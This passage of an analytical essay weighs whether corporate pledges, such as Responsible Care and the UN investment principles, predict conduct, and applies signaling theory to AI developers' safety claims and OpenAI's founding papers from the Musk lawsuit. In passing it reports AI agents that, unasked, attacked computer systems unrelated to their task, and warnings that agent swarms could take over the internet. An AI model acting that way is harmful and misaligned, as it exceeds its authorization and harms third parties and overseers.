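The study is weaker as evidence that signing changed nothing. One or two years is a short time to change how a company with 100,000 employees operates, and the years after signing included the pandemic. Dammann and Lawrence (2024) found that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Leaving a country can cost a lot of money, so this is good evidence of willingness to act, though signatories and non-signatories alike were under intense public pressure to leave.

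### Funds that pledged to invest responsibly

Investors who sign the UN Principles for Responsible Investment, launched in 2006, commit to considering environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they choose investments. By the end of 2021, nearly 4,000 signatories together managed more than $120 trillion.

Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG*, studied 448 actively managed American mutual funds run by 86 firms, mainly comparing the six quarters before and after the firms signed the pledge. After signing, the flow of new money into the funds rose by about 4.9% of their assets per quarter. But the companies in their portfolios did not score better on ESG ratings from any of three providers, and a comparison with similar funds that had not signed gave the same result. The exception was the funds that Kim and Yoon classed as quantitative, which improved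 slightly.

ESG ratings are an unreliable measure. The portfolio scores from two of the providers, MSCI and Sustainalytics, had a correlation of only 0.07, so at least one of them must be a poor measure of what the funds were trying to improve. Kim and Yoon also couldn't observe whether fund managers privately pressed companies to change.

But ratings can detect a difference between signatories and other investors. *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) examined institutional investors around the world and found a difference outside the United States. Signatories' portfolios there scored about 13% of a standard deviation higher than non-signatories', and signatories' scores rose by about 14% of a standard deviation after they joined. American signatories scored no better than other American investors and did not improve after joining.

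The pledge predicted only slightly better conduct outside the United States. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 13% of a standard deviation means a randomly chosen signatory would outscore a randomly chosen non-signatory about 54% of the time.

Gibson Brandon and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between countries. Only American investors attracted more money after signing, so they had a stronger commercial reason to sign. American fund managers were also less sure that the law allowed them to consider ESG issues on behalf of their clients. In Britain, signatories improved relative to non-signatories after the Law Commission clarified in 2013 that fund managers could consider these issues. Some American signatories may therefore have wanted to keep the pledge but worried about being sued. Responsible investing was also less established in the United States. The researchers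 could not determine which reason mattered most.

### Whether weaker performers sign for cover

Chemical companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more than their peers, and Roundtable signatories had more violations. Gibson Brandon and colleagues found that American investors with poor recent returns were more likely to sign the UN principles. American signatories that reported doing nothing about ESG issues had portfolio scores 26% of a standard deviation below those of investors who had not signed.

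Companies that behave badly may sign pledges to hide it. King and Lenox describe two ways this could work. When every company follows the same code on paper, outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones. After an accident, a member can also cite its participation as evidence that it had not been careless.

But dirty companies also have the most to learn from a program that teaches pollution control, so the membership list could look the same whether companies joined sincerely or cynically. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join in later years or that clean ones left to avoid being associated with them.

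The Roundtable evidence on this point is also ambiguous. Another 59 companies signed later, after seeing how the public had reacted. Raghunandan and Rajgopal had usable data on 40 of them and found that their records did not differ from those of non-signatories. They argue that the original signatories took a bigger risk and so must have had a stronger reason to sign, possibly a wish to distract attention from their records. This explanation is possible, but the finding gives it little support, because the opposite finding could have been explained just as easily. If the late signatories had had the worse records, someone could have said that they were copying a gesture once it was safe.

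Kim and Yoon are more careful about motive. They define a "greenwasher" as a fund that cares a lot about money and little about ESG issues, and accept that nobody can observe either directly. They show mathematically that a fund is more likely to be a greenwasher if it was rewarded financially and didn't improve, but how likely depends on how common greenwashers were to begin with, which they don't know. They also cite a 2017 survey suggesting that fund managers received no ESG training. A firm's leaders could have signed sincerely without working out who would do the work, and their record would look much like a greenwasher's.

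### Monitoring and penalties

King and Lenox thought Responsible Care failed to cut pollution faster because nobody outside the industry checked members or punished them. They contrasted it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that, according to the scholar Joseph Rees, greatly reduced the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. A federal regulator backed the institute, which had twice shared its assessment of a member with the regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

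This is a reasonable explanation, but it comes from comparing two programs that differed in other ways too. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition among them, so a plant that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to one that didn't. Trade associations also can't simply copy the arrangement, because antitrust law often restricts how they can punish members.

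Defenders of Responsible Care could reply that critics were judging an old version of the program. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), they said a modernized management system had replaced the codes and a new mandatory security program included third-party checks. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later said a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the program. The results from the 1990s are therefore evidence about a pledge without outside checks, and applying them to every later version would be unfair.

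The UN principles had little enforcement during the years Kim and Yoon studied. The organization introduced minimum requirements in 2018, including a responsible-investment policy covering more than half of a signatory's assets, but it gave signatories two years to comply and removed none until 2020. A study of American funds before and after 2020 would be a better test of the effect of penalties than the nuclear comparison.

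A legal duty may achieve little if nobody enforces it. Many American states let a business register as a benefit corporation, a form closely related to the public benefit corporation. Its directors must consider a public purpose as well as shareholders' interests, and most of these states also require regular public reports on that purpose. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten of the companies he checked had complied with the reporting requirement. He measured only reporting, so the other companies may still have been doing good work, but outsiders had no easy way to find out.

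### A starting estimate for unmonitored pledges

If a company signs a broad pledge that nobody checks, the best starting assumption is that it will behave about as well as a similar company that signed nothing. Signers did worse than similar companies on violations and pollution, and slightly better on investments outside the United States and on leaving Russia. The only large improvement was a drop in accidents at chemical plants, where companies had their own reasons to do what they had pledged.

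None of these researchers counted how many promises companies kept, which would have been hard because a company can't clearly break a promise of "ongoing reduction" that names no amount. The average effect could be near zero even if the pledge led some signatories to improve a lot, because others may have relaxed once they had signed. An effect near zero also doesn't imply that signatories were insincere, since good intentions without money or staff behind them would produce the same result.

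The estimate should arguably be lower in industries where outsiders can measure less, because companies that know nobody can measure their conduct have even less reason to keep a vague pledge. King and Lenox could do their study only because American law makes factories report emissions, and they thought similar research would be almost impossible in many other industries.

The estimate is least reliable for new companies and for specific promises. An association wrote each of these pledges, and most of the signatories were established businesses with habits that signing was unlikely to change. A founder who builds a company around a public aim can hire people who share it and choose products that suit it. A specific promise of restraint, such as never selling customers' location records, gives employees and journalists something definite to check. For such promises, a record of what each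 company did, such as the audits that score AI developers on their pledges, is more useful than an average from chemical makers and mutual funds.

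## When a stated motive is informative, and whether AI developers resemble the earlier ventures

Economists have studied when a listener should believe a speaker who has something to gain. Their answers apply fairly directly to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies present safety as central to their work and warn that AI could do enormous harm.

### When cheap talk is worth believing

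Cheap talk can be informative even when the speaker would lie whenever it helped them. Farrell and Rabin (1996) illustrate this in *Cheap Talk* with a company that has an easy job and a hard job to fill, and an applicant, Sally, who alone knows how able she is. Suppose able people would be bored in the easy job and less able people would be miserable in the hard one. Sally has no reason to lie, so the company can ask her. But if the hard job pays more and she wants it whether or not she is able, she will say she is able, and the company will learn nothing from her answer.

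A developer's claim to care about safety is like Sally's claim when the hard job pays more, because careful and careless developers both want customers, recruits and regulators to think they are careful. A claim that AI is dangerous is somewhat different. Developers would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else, so they share some of the public's interest in an accurate warning, but they might also attract more investment if people overestimated how powerful their models are.

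In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled this partial overlap. They found that the speaker can credibly report only a range containing the truth, and that talk is more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows the true figure. The public wants its response to match the danger, but the developer wants a response 10 points higher. The developer can't credibly announce an exact number, because the public would subtract 10 to correct for exaggeration, and the developer would then add 20.

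It can credibly say "low" or "high", though, if the public takes "low" to mean 0 to 30 and "high" to mean 30 to 100. The public would then respond at the midpoint of the reported range, 15 or 65. A developer whose model is at 20 would like a response of 30. It tells the truth because 15 is much closer to 30 than 65 is. If the developer wanted a response 25 or more points too high, no dividing line would make its reports credible, and the public should ignore them. So a developer with modest reasons to exaggerate can still tell us roughly whether the danger is high, but we shouldn't trust a precise forecast on its word alone.

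Developers also speak to several audiences at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, give the example of a company that wants bond-rating agencies to think it is profitable and its union to think it is poor. Neither should believe what the company tells it in private. But if the company has to tell both the same thing in public, its incentives to overstate and understate its profits conflict, and it may tell the truth. Similarly, an AI developer's warning that impresses investors might frighten customers or lead legislators to restrict the product, which makes exaggeration riskier. This check is weaker if the developer cares much more about investors than about its other audiences, as it might just before selling shares to the public.

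### What makes a signal costly enough

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how an act can be informative when talk isn't. In his example, an employer can't tell which workers are worth 1 to the company and which are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would spend 1.5 to gain 1, so she doesn't get the education. A more productive worker would spend 0.75 to gain 1, so she does, and the employer can tell the two groups apart.

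This works for any requirement between 1 and 2 units. Everyone meets a requirement below 1 and nobody meets one above 2, so in either case the employer learns nothing. An expensive signal is therefore informative only if it costs more for people who lack the quality than for people who have it.

A rich company can spend heavily on safety research and publish it without much sacrifice, whatever its motives, and the research may also improve its products and help it recruit. Spending on safety is better evidence of a safety motive when it doesn't bring these benefits.

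CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in 2023 and described four kinds of costly signal:

| Kind of signal | When the company pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building test facilities |
| Installment costs | Over the following years | Continued verification of its systems |
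| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

Tying hands is the doubtful case, because a public commitment binds a company only if customers, staff or a court will punish it for breaking the commitment. Otherwise the commitment is cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a later theoretical paper, treats cheap talk and statements that can't be false as opposite ends of a continuum. A sentence about safety in a document for investors, who can sue over false statements, is therefore better evidence than the same sentence in a blog post.

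Outsiders also need to ask how easily a company could fake a signal, which *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls "fakeability". For example, a company could set up a safety committee and never let it delay anything.

### How much a statement or a promise should change our minds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

*odds of sincerity afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance that a sincere firm would do this ÷ chance that an insincere firm would)*

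A firm counts as sincere here if its leaders would give up substantial profit for safety, even if their motives are mixed. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose we start with even odds that a firm is sincere, and the firm says that safety is the reason it exists. If 95% of sincere firms and 80% of insincere firms would say this, the odds rise by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, and the probability that the firm is sincere goes from 50% to 54%.

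The firm then makes a promise that is expensive to keep. Suppose 60% of sincere firms and 10% of insincere ones would keep it. If the firm keeps it, the odds that it is sincere rise sixfold, to about 7.1 to 1, and our belief rises to 88%. If the firm breaks it, we multiply the earlier odds by 40% ÷ 90%, because 40% of sincere firms and 90% of insincere ones would break it, and our belief falls to about 35%.

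The starting point matters a lot, as the same calculation shows for a skeptic and for an admirer:

| Belief in sincerity at the start | After the statement | If the firm then keeps the promise | If it breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 64% | 12% |
| 50% | 54% | 88% | 35% |
| 80% | 83% | 97% | 68% |

The skeptic and the admirer could both update correctly on the same broken promise and still disagree about whether the firm is sincere. But their views should move in the same direction, and neither should move much because of the statement alone. The signatories of public-interest pledges behaved about as well as similar companies that signed nothing, so even 95% against 80% may overstate how informative a broad statement is.

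Multiplying the two factors assumes that they are independent once we know whether a firm is sincere. Among insincere firms, for instance, those that talk about safety must be as likely to keep the promise as those that don't. That could easily be wrong, because an insincere firm that talks constantly about safety has a reputation to protect. It might keep a visible promise 30% of the time rather than 10%, in which case keeping the promise would raise our belief that the firm is sincere only to 70%.

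The same problem arises when a firm breaks several promises. If one funding crisis leads it to break four, those breaches are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

### The case for expecting the same pattern

One argument for applying the record of cars, maps and speakers to AI is that some of the companies are the same. Google started all but one of the main ventures in cars and maps, and now develops the Gemini models. Amazon makes AI models as well as Alexa. But this overlap is weak evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't involved in the earlier ventures. Google's record is also mixed, since Waymo's safety claim has held up well but Google failed to supervise the Street View cars.

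AI developers also have investors who expect a return, as Waymo does. Google and Amazon have large stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft has one in OpenAI. How much these investors can influence a decision about safety depends on their legal rights and on how soon the developer needs more money.

The need for capital is the strongest premise in the argument that AI developers resemble the earlier ventures. Amazon became more willing to put advertisements on Alexa after its devices business lost more than $25 billion, and AI development costs far more than smart speakers did. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are considering share offerings that could value them at around a trillion dollars. Investors who pay that much will expect very large profits, and a promise to hold back a profitable model would conflict with that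 expectation.

Competition adds to the pressure, because a developer that delays a model for safety testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" (Amodei, 2026).

Together these premises give good reason to expect drift, but much weaker reason to expect pretext, because there is no good evidence that the leaders of any of the earlier ventures lied about their purpose. Outsiders probably miss some pretexts, but the histories of Waymo and Google Maps don't support the claim that AI developers never cared about safety.

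The earlier ventures also mostly claimed they would bring benefits, while many of the disputed promises in AI are promises of restraint. There is less evidence about promises of restraint, and it is more discouraging. Amazon's statement about voice recordings was literally true but misleading, and the government accused the company of breaking its assurances about deleting children's data.

### Where AI developers differ

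Google promoted self-driving cars by saying they would save lives. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and that his industry must slow down. No chief executive of the earlier ventures talked about the product this way. Whether such a warning is evidence of sincerity depends on how often an insincere developer would say the same thing, which is the point in dispute when people argue over whether these warnings are marketing.

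Some founders also worried about AI before they could make money from doing so. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the subject. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time. In a 2017 interview, when he worked at OpenAI, he said that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate.

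The 2013 document is particularly useful because it doesn't rely on Amodei's memory. It is better evidence than Thrun's talk about his friend's death, which he gave while promoting Google's cars. The 2017 interview is a little weaker, since OpenAI was already paying Amodei to work on safety. Together they make it very unlikely that he invented the concern to sell Claude. They can't show how much the concern affects his decisions now that he runs a company with investors and competitors.

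Some developers also adopted unusual governance. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on Amodei's website, describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance its public purpose with shareholders' interests. This duty gives them some protection if they choose safety over profit, but it doesn't force them to do so. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the duty. An insincere company could therefore adopt the form fairly easily, which makes it a weak signal by Spence's test. Giving an outside body the power to stop a release would be a much stronger signal.

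### Whether warnings are a sales pitch

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio, a professor of communication, replied that a warning can be both true and good advertising. If people think a product could end civilization, they will probably also think it can handle everyday tasks such as email, and investors will see why it needs so much money.

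Others doubt that the danger is real. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls the talk of extinction a fantasy that insiders use to present their work as supremely important and deserving of unprecedented investment. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes it as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

Competitors have made the accusation too. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, according to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*. The company considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a public release and gave access only to selected partners. OpenAI's chief executive accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. By September, Altman was warning about the dangers of advanced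 models himself.

Serazio's version is the hardest to refute because it is about the warnings' effect. He says they help to sell AI "intentional or not", which could be true even if everyone giving them were completely sincere, so it is not evidence of a pretext.

Alexander's reply is about motive. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, began campaigning the same year. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize it. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, isn't worried about these risks and runs a $3 billion AI company.

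This evidence counts against Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story. If many researchers with nothing to sell hold a view, it isn't surprising that some who start companies hold it too, and we don't need a marketing plan to explain why they say so. The evidence doesn't prove that the danger is real, since experts can be wrong together.

The warnings are also odd marketing for customers. Amodei's essay dwells on an incident in which OpenAI's agents, unasked, attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. A business might pay more for a powerful system, but not for one that does this. The warnings also put developers at odds with President Trump, who has called talk of risks to humanity a hoax. Investors are a more plausible audience, because they might accept a product that is hard to control today if they expect it to be enormously valuable later.

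So it is reasonable to think that developers notice when a warning attracts money, and perhaps choose their words accordingly. There is very little evidence for the stronger claim that they don't believe the warnings, and anyone who makes it has to explain why Amodei was already worried in 2013.

### Distraction and favorable regulation

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that focusing on extinction draws attention away from present dangers. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), she pointed out that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, likewise says that Anthropic has focused on future catastrophes rather than harm from current chatbots, and used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

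Shoker and Khlaaf are right that a company can be sincere about one danger and neglect another. It is harder to know whether warnings about extinction cause the neglect, since concern about runaway AI could also lead legislators to require testing that catches more ordinary failures. To settle this, somebody would need to measure whether coverage or regulation of present harms fell when those warnings increased.

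The most common accusation, according to Alexander, is that developers want regulation that protects them from competitors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, dismisses calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, by contrast, wants much tougher regulation, but thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. The government would require other companies to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses, so Anthropic would have to change little while its rivals caught up.

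Requiring a safety test that a company already uses may burden its rivals, but the company's support for the requirement isn't much evidence of insincerity. A company that believed in the test would already use it and would want its rivals to use it too. An insincere company trying to burden its rivals would propose the same rule. We would learn much more from whether the company supported or opposed a rule that hurt it more than its competitors.

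Karpf's criticism of the details is stronger. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access employees have, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have the government's power behind them. Evaluators whom Anthropic could remove might hesitate to offend it, and poorly paid ones might hope for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

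Amodei also asks governments to require this access at other frontier companies. But until a law exists, Anthropic's commitment depends on its willingness to keep admitting people who criticize it.

### Whether sincerity survives pressure

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't find this very reassuring. He thinks Amodei's concern "takes a back seat" to commercial ambition, and observes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

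Amodei could answer that commercial success is part of the plan. He writes that Anthropic has tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed, so that others compete on safety too. The strategy is coherent and a sincere person could hold it, but it can justify almost any profitable decision, because more money brings more influence. A leader who thinks rivals are reckless even has a safety reason to move faster.

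Suppose, in another invented example, that a sincere developer would sacrifice up to $2 billion to keep a safety promise, while an insincere one would sacrifice up to $200 million to protect its reputation. Both would keep a promise that costs $100 million, and neither would keep one that costs $10 billion. Only the sincere developer would keep one that costs $1 billion, so only that promise distinguishes them, for the same reason that Spence's employer has to require between 1 and 2 units of education.

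As AI becomes more valuable, developers lose more money by holding back a model, and competition could make their most important promises so expensive to keep that even sincere developers break them. Investors might also replace a leader who accepted very large losses, or refuse to fund the company again. Knowing that a chief executive is sincere would then help us predict many small and medium-sized decisions but not the largest ones, which matter most if the warnings about AI's dangers are right.

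A single company's conduct can also be evidence both for and against its stated motives. In early 2026 Anthropic weakened its unilateral safety commitments and, within days, the Pentagon penalized it for refusing to allow two military uses of Claude, according to The Next Web. Neither greed nor principle alone easily explains both decisions.

### What each side should expect to see

People who think AI developers will follow the earlier ventures and people who think the safety motive will hold should make different predictions about what developers will do when safety requires a large sacrifice.

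| Situation | If commercial pressure decides | If the safety motive carries real weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tests find a serious problem just after a rival releases a similar model | The company releases on schedule and reinterprets or rewrites its rule | The company delays and loses business |
| A proposed law would cost the company more than its rivals | It lobbies against the law or asks for an exemption | It supports the law, or at least doesn't fight it |
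| Outside evaluators write an embarrassing report | The report stays private, or the evaluators lose access | The company publishes the report and the evaluators stay |
| The company has finished selling shares to the public | Its warnings become rarer and vaguer | Its warnings continue, including in documents that investors can sue over |
| Money runs short | The company cuts safety staff and their computing power first | Safety work loses no more than other work |

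Much of what AI developers do shouldn't count as evidence for or against their sincerity, because sincere and insincere developers would both do it. Examples include giving speeches about danger, publishing safety research and supporting rules that a company already follows. OpenAI told the Associated Press, in the report that ABC News carried, that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. That could be a sacrifice, but its size depends on how long the pause lasted, what the company did with its computers in the meantime, and whether rivals kept going.

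Conduct in these situations would still reveal little about why the founders started their companies. Their private messages from the time are better evidence.

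## OpenAI: private papers disclosed in court

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer for which many of the founders' private messages are public. Elon Musk, who helped start OpenAI and left in 2018, sued it in 2024. The two sides have since released emails, text messages and parts of co-founder Greg Brockman's journal. Documents like these decided the census case, and far fewer are available for the earlier ventures.

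### The founding announcement

On December 11, 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit that would do AI research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It aimed to build value for everyone instead of for shareholders. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. Musk and Sam Altman, now the chief executive, were co-chairs, and donors had committed $1 billion.

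The promise about patents was a restraint claim, since an ordinary company would charge for them. OpenAI's nonprofit status is harder to classify, because the founders did not say how long it would last. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI argued at trial that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. The announcement contains no such promise, but the founders wrote that they believed "the goal and the structure are right", and a donor or recruit who read that had little reason to expect a different structure within four years.

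The $1 billion figure was the least reliable part of the announcement. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce ten times as much to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever other donors did not give. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI (2024) put the actual donations at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, or very roughly a seventh of the announced sum. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition*, Brockman also conceded that he never gave the $100,000 he had mentioned in an email asking others to donate.

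The announcement on OpenAI's website has changed slightly since it was published. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which copied the text that day, has the founders wanting AI to be as broadly distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The present page has only "as possible". In the original, "safely" limited how widely AI would be shared. OpenAI has since had to defend sharing less than it once did, and the original wording would have helped it do so, so the deletion may not be the quiet downgrading of safety that it looks like.

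### Plans to share less

Three weeks after the launch, someone whose name the court papers conceal warned Musk that giving AI away would not make it safe and might make it more dangerous. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

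OpenAI quoted this exchange in the main text of its 2024 post to show that Musk had agreed, but cut Sutskever's sentence short with an ellipsis. In the omitted part, Sutskever said that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI had given the public only one reason for its openness, that the benefits of AI should be widely spread. Sutskever, its research director, also valued openness as a way to hire people, though he may well have believed in both reasons.

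The founders were not hiding the plan to share less. In March 2016 Brockman proposed telling a fact-checker at Wired magazine that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. But in its tax returns for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", and gave no end date.

A company that sells AI models also gains from keeping its methods secret, so critics reasonably suspect that safety is an excuse for secrecy. The 2016 emails show that OpenAI's leaders were making the safety argument when they had no product to protect, but the emails can't show why OpenAI later withheld any particular model.

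### The for-profit talks of 2017

In November 2015, before OpenAI launched, Musk told Altman that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better than the nonprofit structure. The question of structure came up again in 2017, when the researchers found that they needed far more computers than they had expected. OpenAI published many of the messages in December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024).

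On July 12, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, might eventually take up to $10 billion of hardware. The next day, Brockman wrote in a text message that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. A week later, Brockman proposed that OpenAI switch to a for-profit in 2018.

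They then disagreed about control. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. In September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation to become the new OpenAI. On September 20, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the terms would let Musk become a dictator over AGI if he chose to. Musk ended the talks and said he would not fund OpenAI again until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he would be giving them "free funding" to create a startup. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Two days later Shivon Zilis, who relayed messages between Musk and the others, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with it too.

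These messages show that in the summer of 2017 Musk and his co-founders all wanted a for-profit, and that they fell out over who would run it. This contradicts the simplest version of Musk's story, in which his co-founders planned a business while he defended a charity. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that Musk had earlier asked the nonprofit to send researchers to help fix Tesla's self-driving software, and that several spent significant time on it. If this account from Musk's opponent is accurate, he had not been very protective of the charity's resources himself.

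Musk's lawyers also quoted notes of a September 2017 call in which he described OpenAI as an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", and argued that he had insisted it remain one. According to the longer notes in OpenAI's post, Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to something essentially philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation or an ordinary one. He added that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". Later in the call he said that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form".

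Musk's remark about the story shows little more than that he cared about OpenAI's reputation, since people with honest reasons also worry about how a decision will look. His case differs from that of the census officials, who went looking for a rationale after the decision and had no idea why their boss wanted the question. The people on this call had already discussed their reason, which was that AGI would cost too much for a charity.

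Brockman used the same phrase in a January 2018 email to Musk, calling the moral high ground "our biggest tool". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had seen elsewhere, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He planned to keep the reputation by earning it, though calling morality a tool sounds cynical. The email was also partly a pitch, since Brockman was writing to a donor who had demanded a commitment to the nonprofit.

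### Brockman's notes of November 6, as Musk's lawyers quoted them

By November 2017 Musk was considering building AGI at Tesla, and Brockman, Sutskever and Altman had to decide what to tell him. Brockman wrote about it in his journal on November 6. In their filing, Musk's lawyers used four passages to argue that his co-founders "secretly had other plans":

- "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp"
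- he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie"
- Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him"
- it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt"

Read on their own, these passages look like a confession by Brockman that he had decided on a for-profit, was lying to Musk about it, and knew he was stealing a charity.

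### The same notes at greater length

OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts, which change the meaning of some passages much more than others.

The line about a lie changes the most when read in context. Immediately after it, Brockman worked out what he could truthfully tell Musk: that "right now we have these concerns" and that they wanted to see how much money they could raise. He was deciding against making a promise because it might turn out to be false. Someone planning to deceive Musk would not have needed this wording.

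Brockman wrote the passage about stealing the nonprofit after a meeting with Musk that had gone well, and he was describing something he thought they should not do, so it is not a confession either. OpenAI created a for-profit company without Musk 16 months later, but he had resigned by then, and OpenAI says he had encouraged them to find their own way to raise billions. That is quite different from forcing him out to convert the charity, though Musk can fairly reply that the charity did not belong to him and that his resignation did not release anyone from its purpose.

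The papers still show a preference for a for-profit, but not a settled plan. Sutskever told the others that he had "some pref" for the b-corp and could be happy with the nonprofit. Altman mostly wanted Sutskever and Brockman to stay motivated. Brockman added that it was "not super clear how we get there". He ranked a b-corp with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to start something new third.

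The admission about honesty holds up best when read in full. In the longer text, Brockman imagines a "very nasty fight" if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit and predicts what Musk would then say, but he writes that Musk would say it *correctly*. The lawyers left out the sentence's last words, "just without him", which make it somewhat worse for OpenAI. The full sentence suggests Brockman thought they had not told Musk plainly that they still wanted a for-profit in which he had no part. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's comment that their preference "was not a secret". A few lines earlier, Brockman had also written that "the true answer is that we want him out".

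What they told Musk that day is still in dispute. Fortune (2026), drawing on the judge's January order, reports that Brockman and Altman assured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and that Brockman wrote the line about a lie after the meeting. If so, he may have been worrying about something they had already said. In OpenAI's extracts, however, the line comes well before his account of the meeting and reads like preparation for it. OpenAI also denies that anyone told Musk they had accepted his terms, which included extra board seats and a promise not to quit. That denial does not rule out a vaguer assurance about the nonprofit, which they could have given while refusing his terms.

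In January 2018 they discussed with Musk a plan to raise $10 billion by selling a new cryptocurrency, which OpenAI says would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. So within three months they were openly proposing something like what Brockman had worried about, which makes a long deception less likely.

OpenAI chose its extracts too. It marked a cut directly after the sentence about Musk's story being correct, where a reader would most want to see what came next.

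### "What will take me to $1B?"

Elsewhere in the journal Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used the question to suggest that Brockman had wanted to get rich more than to serve humanity.

Reporters disagree about the entry's date. Local News Matters gives August 2017, Fortune September 2017, and Sherwood News August 21, 2018. *What Will Take Me To $1B?* (Atkins, 2026) places the entry days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. That would be the most damaging date, because Brockman would have been privately planning to make a fortune while professing commitment to a nonprofit.

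The year 2018 is almost certainly a slip. In the entry, Brockman was weighing whether to accept Musk as leader, and thought that Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Musk withdrew those terms on September 20, 2017, and left OpenAI the following February. Brockman most likely wrote the entry earlier, while everyone, including Musk, was openly negotiating shares in a for-profit.

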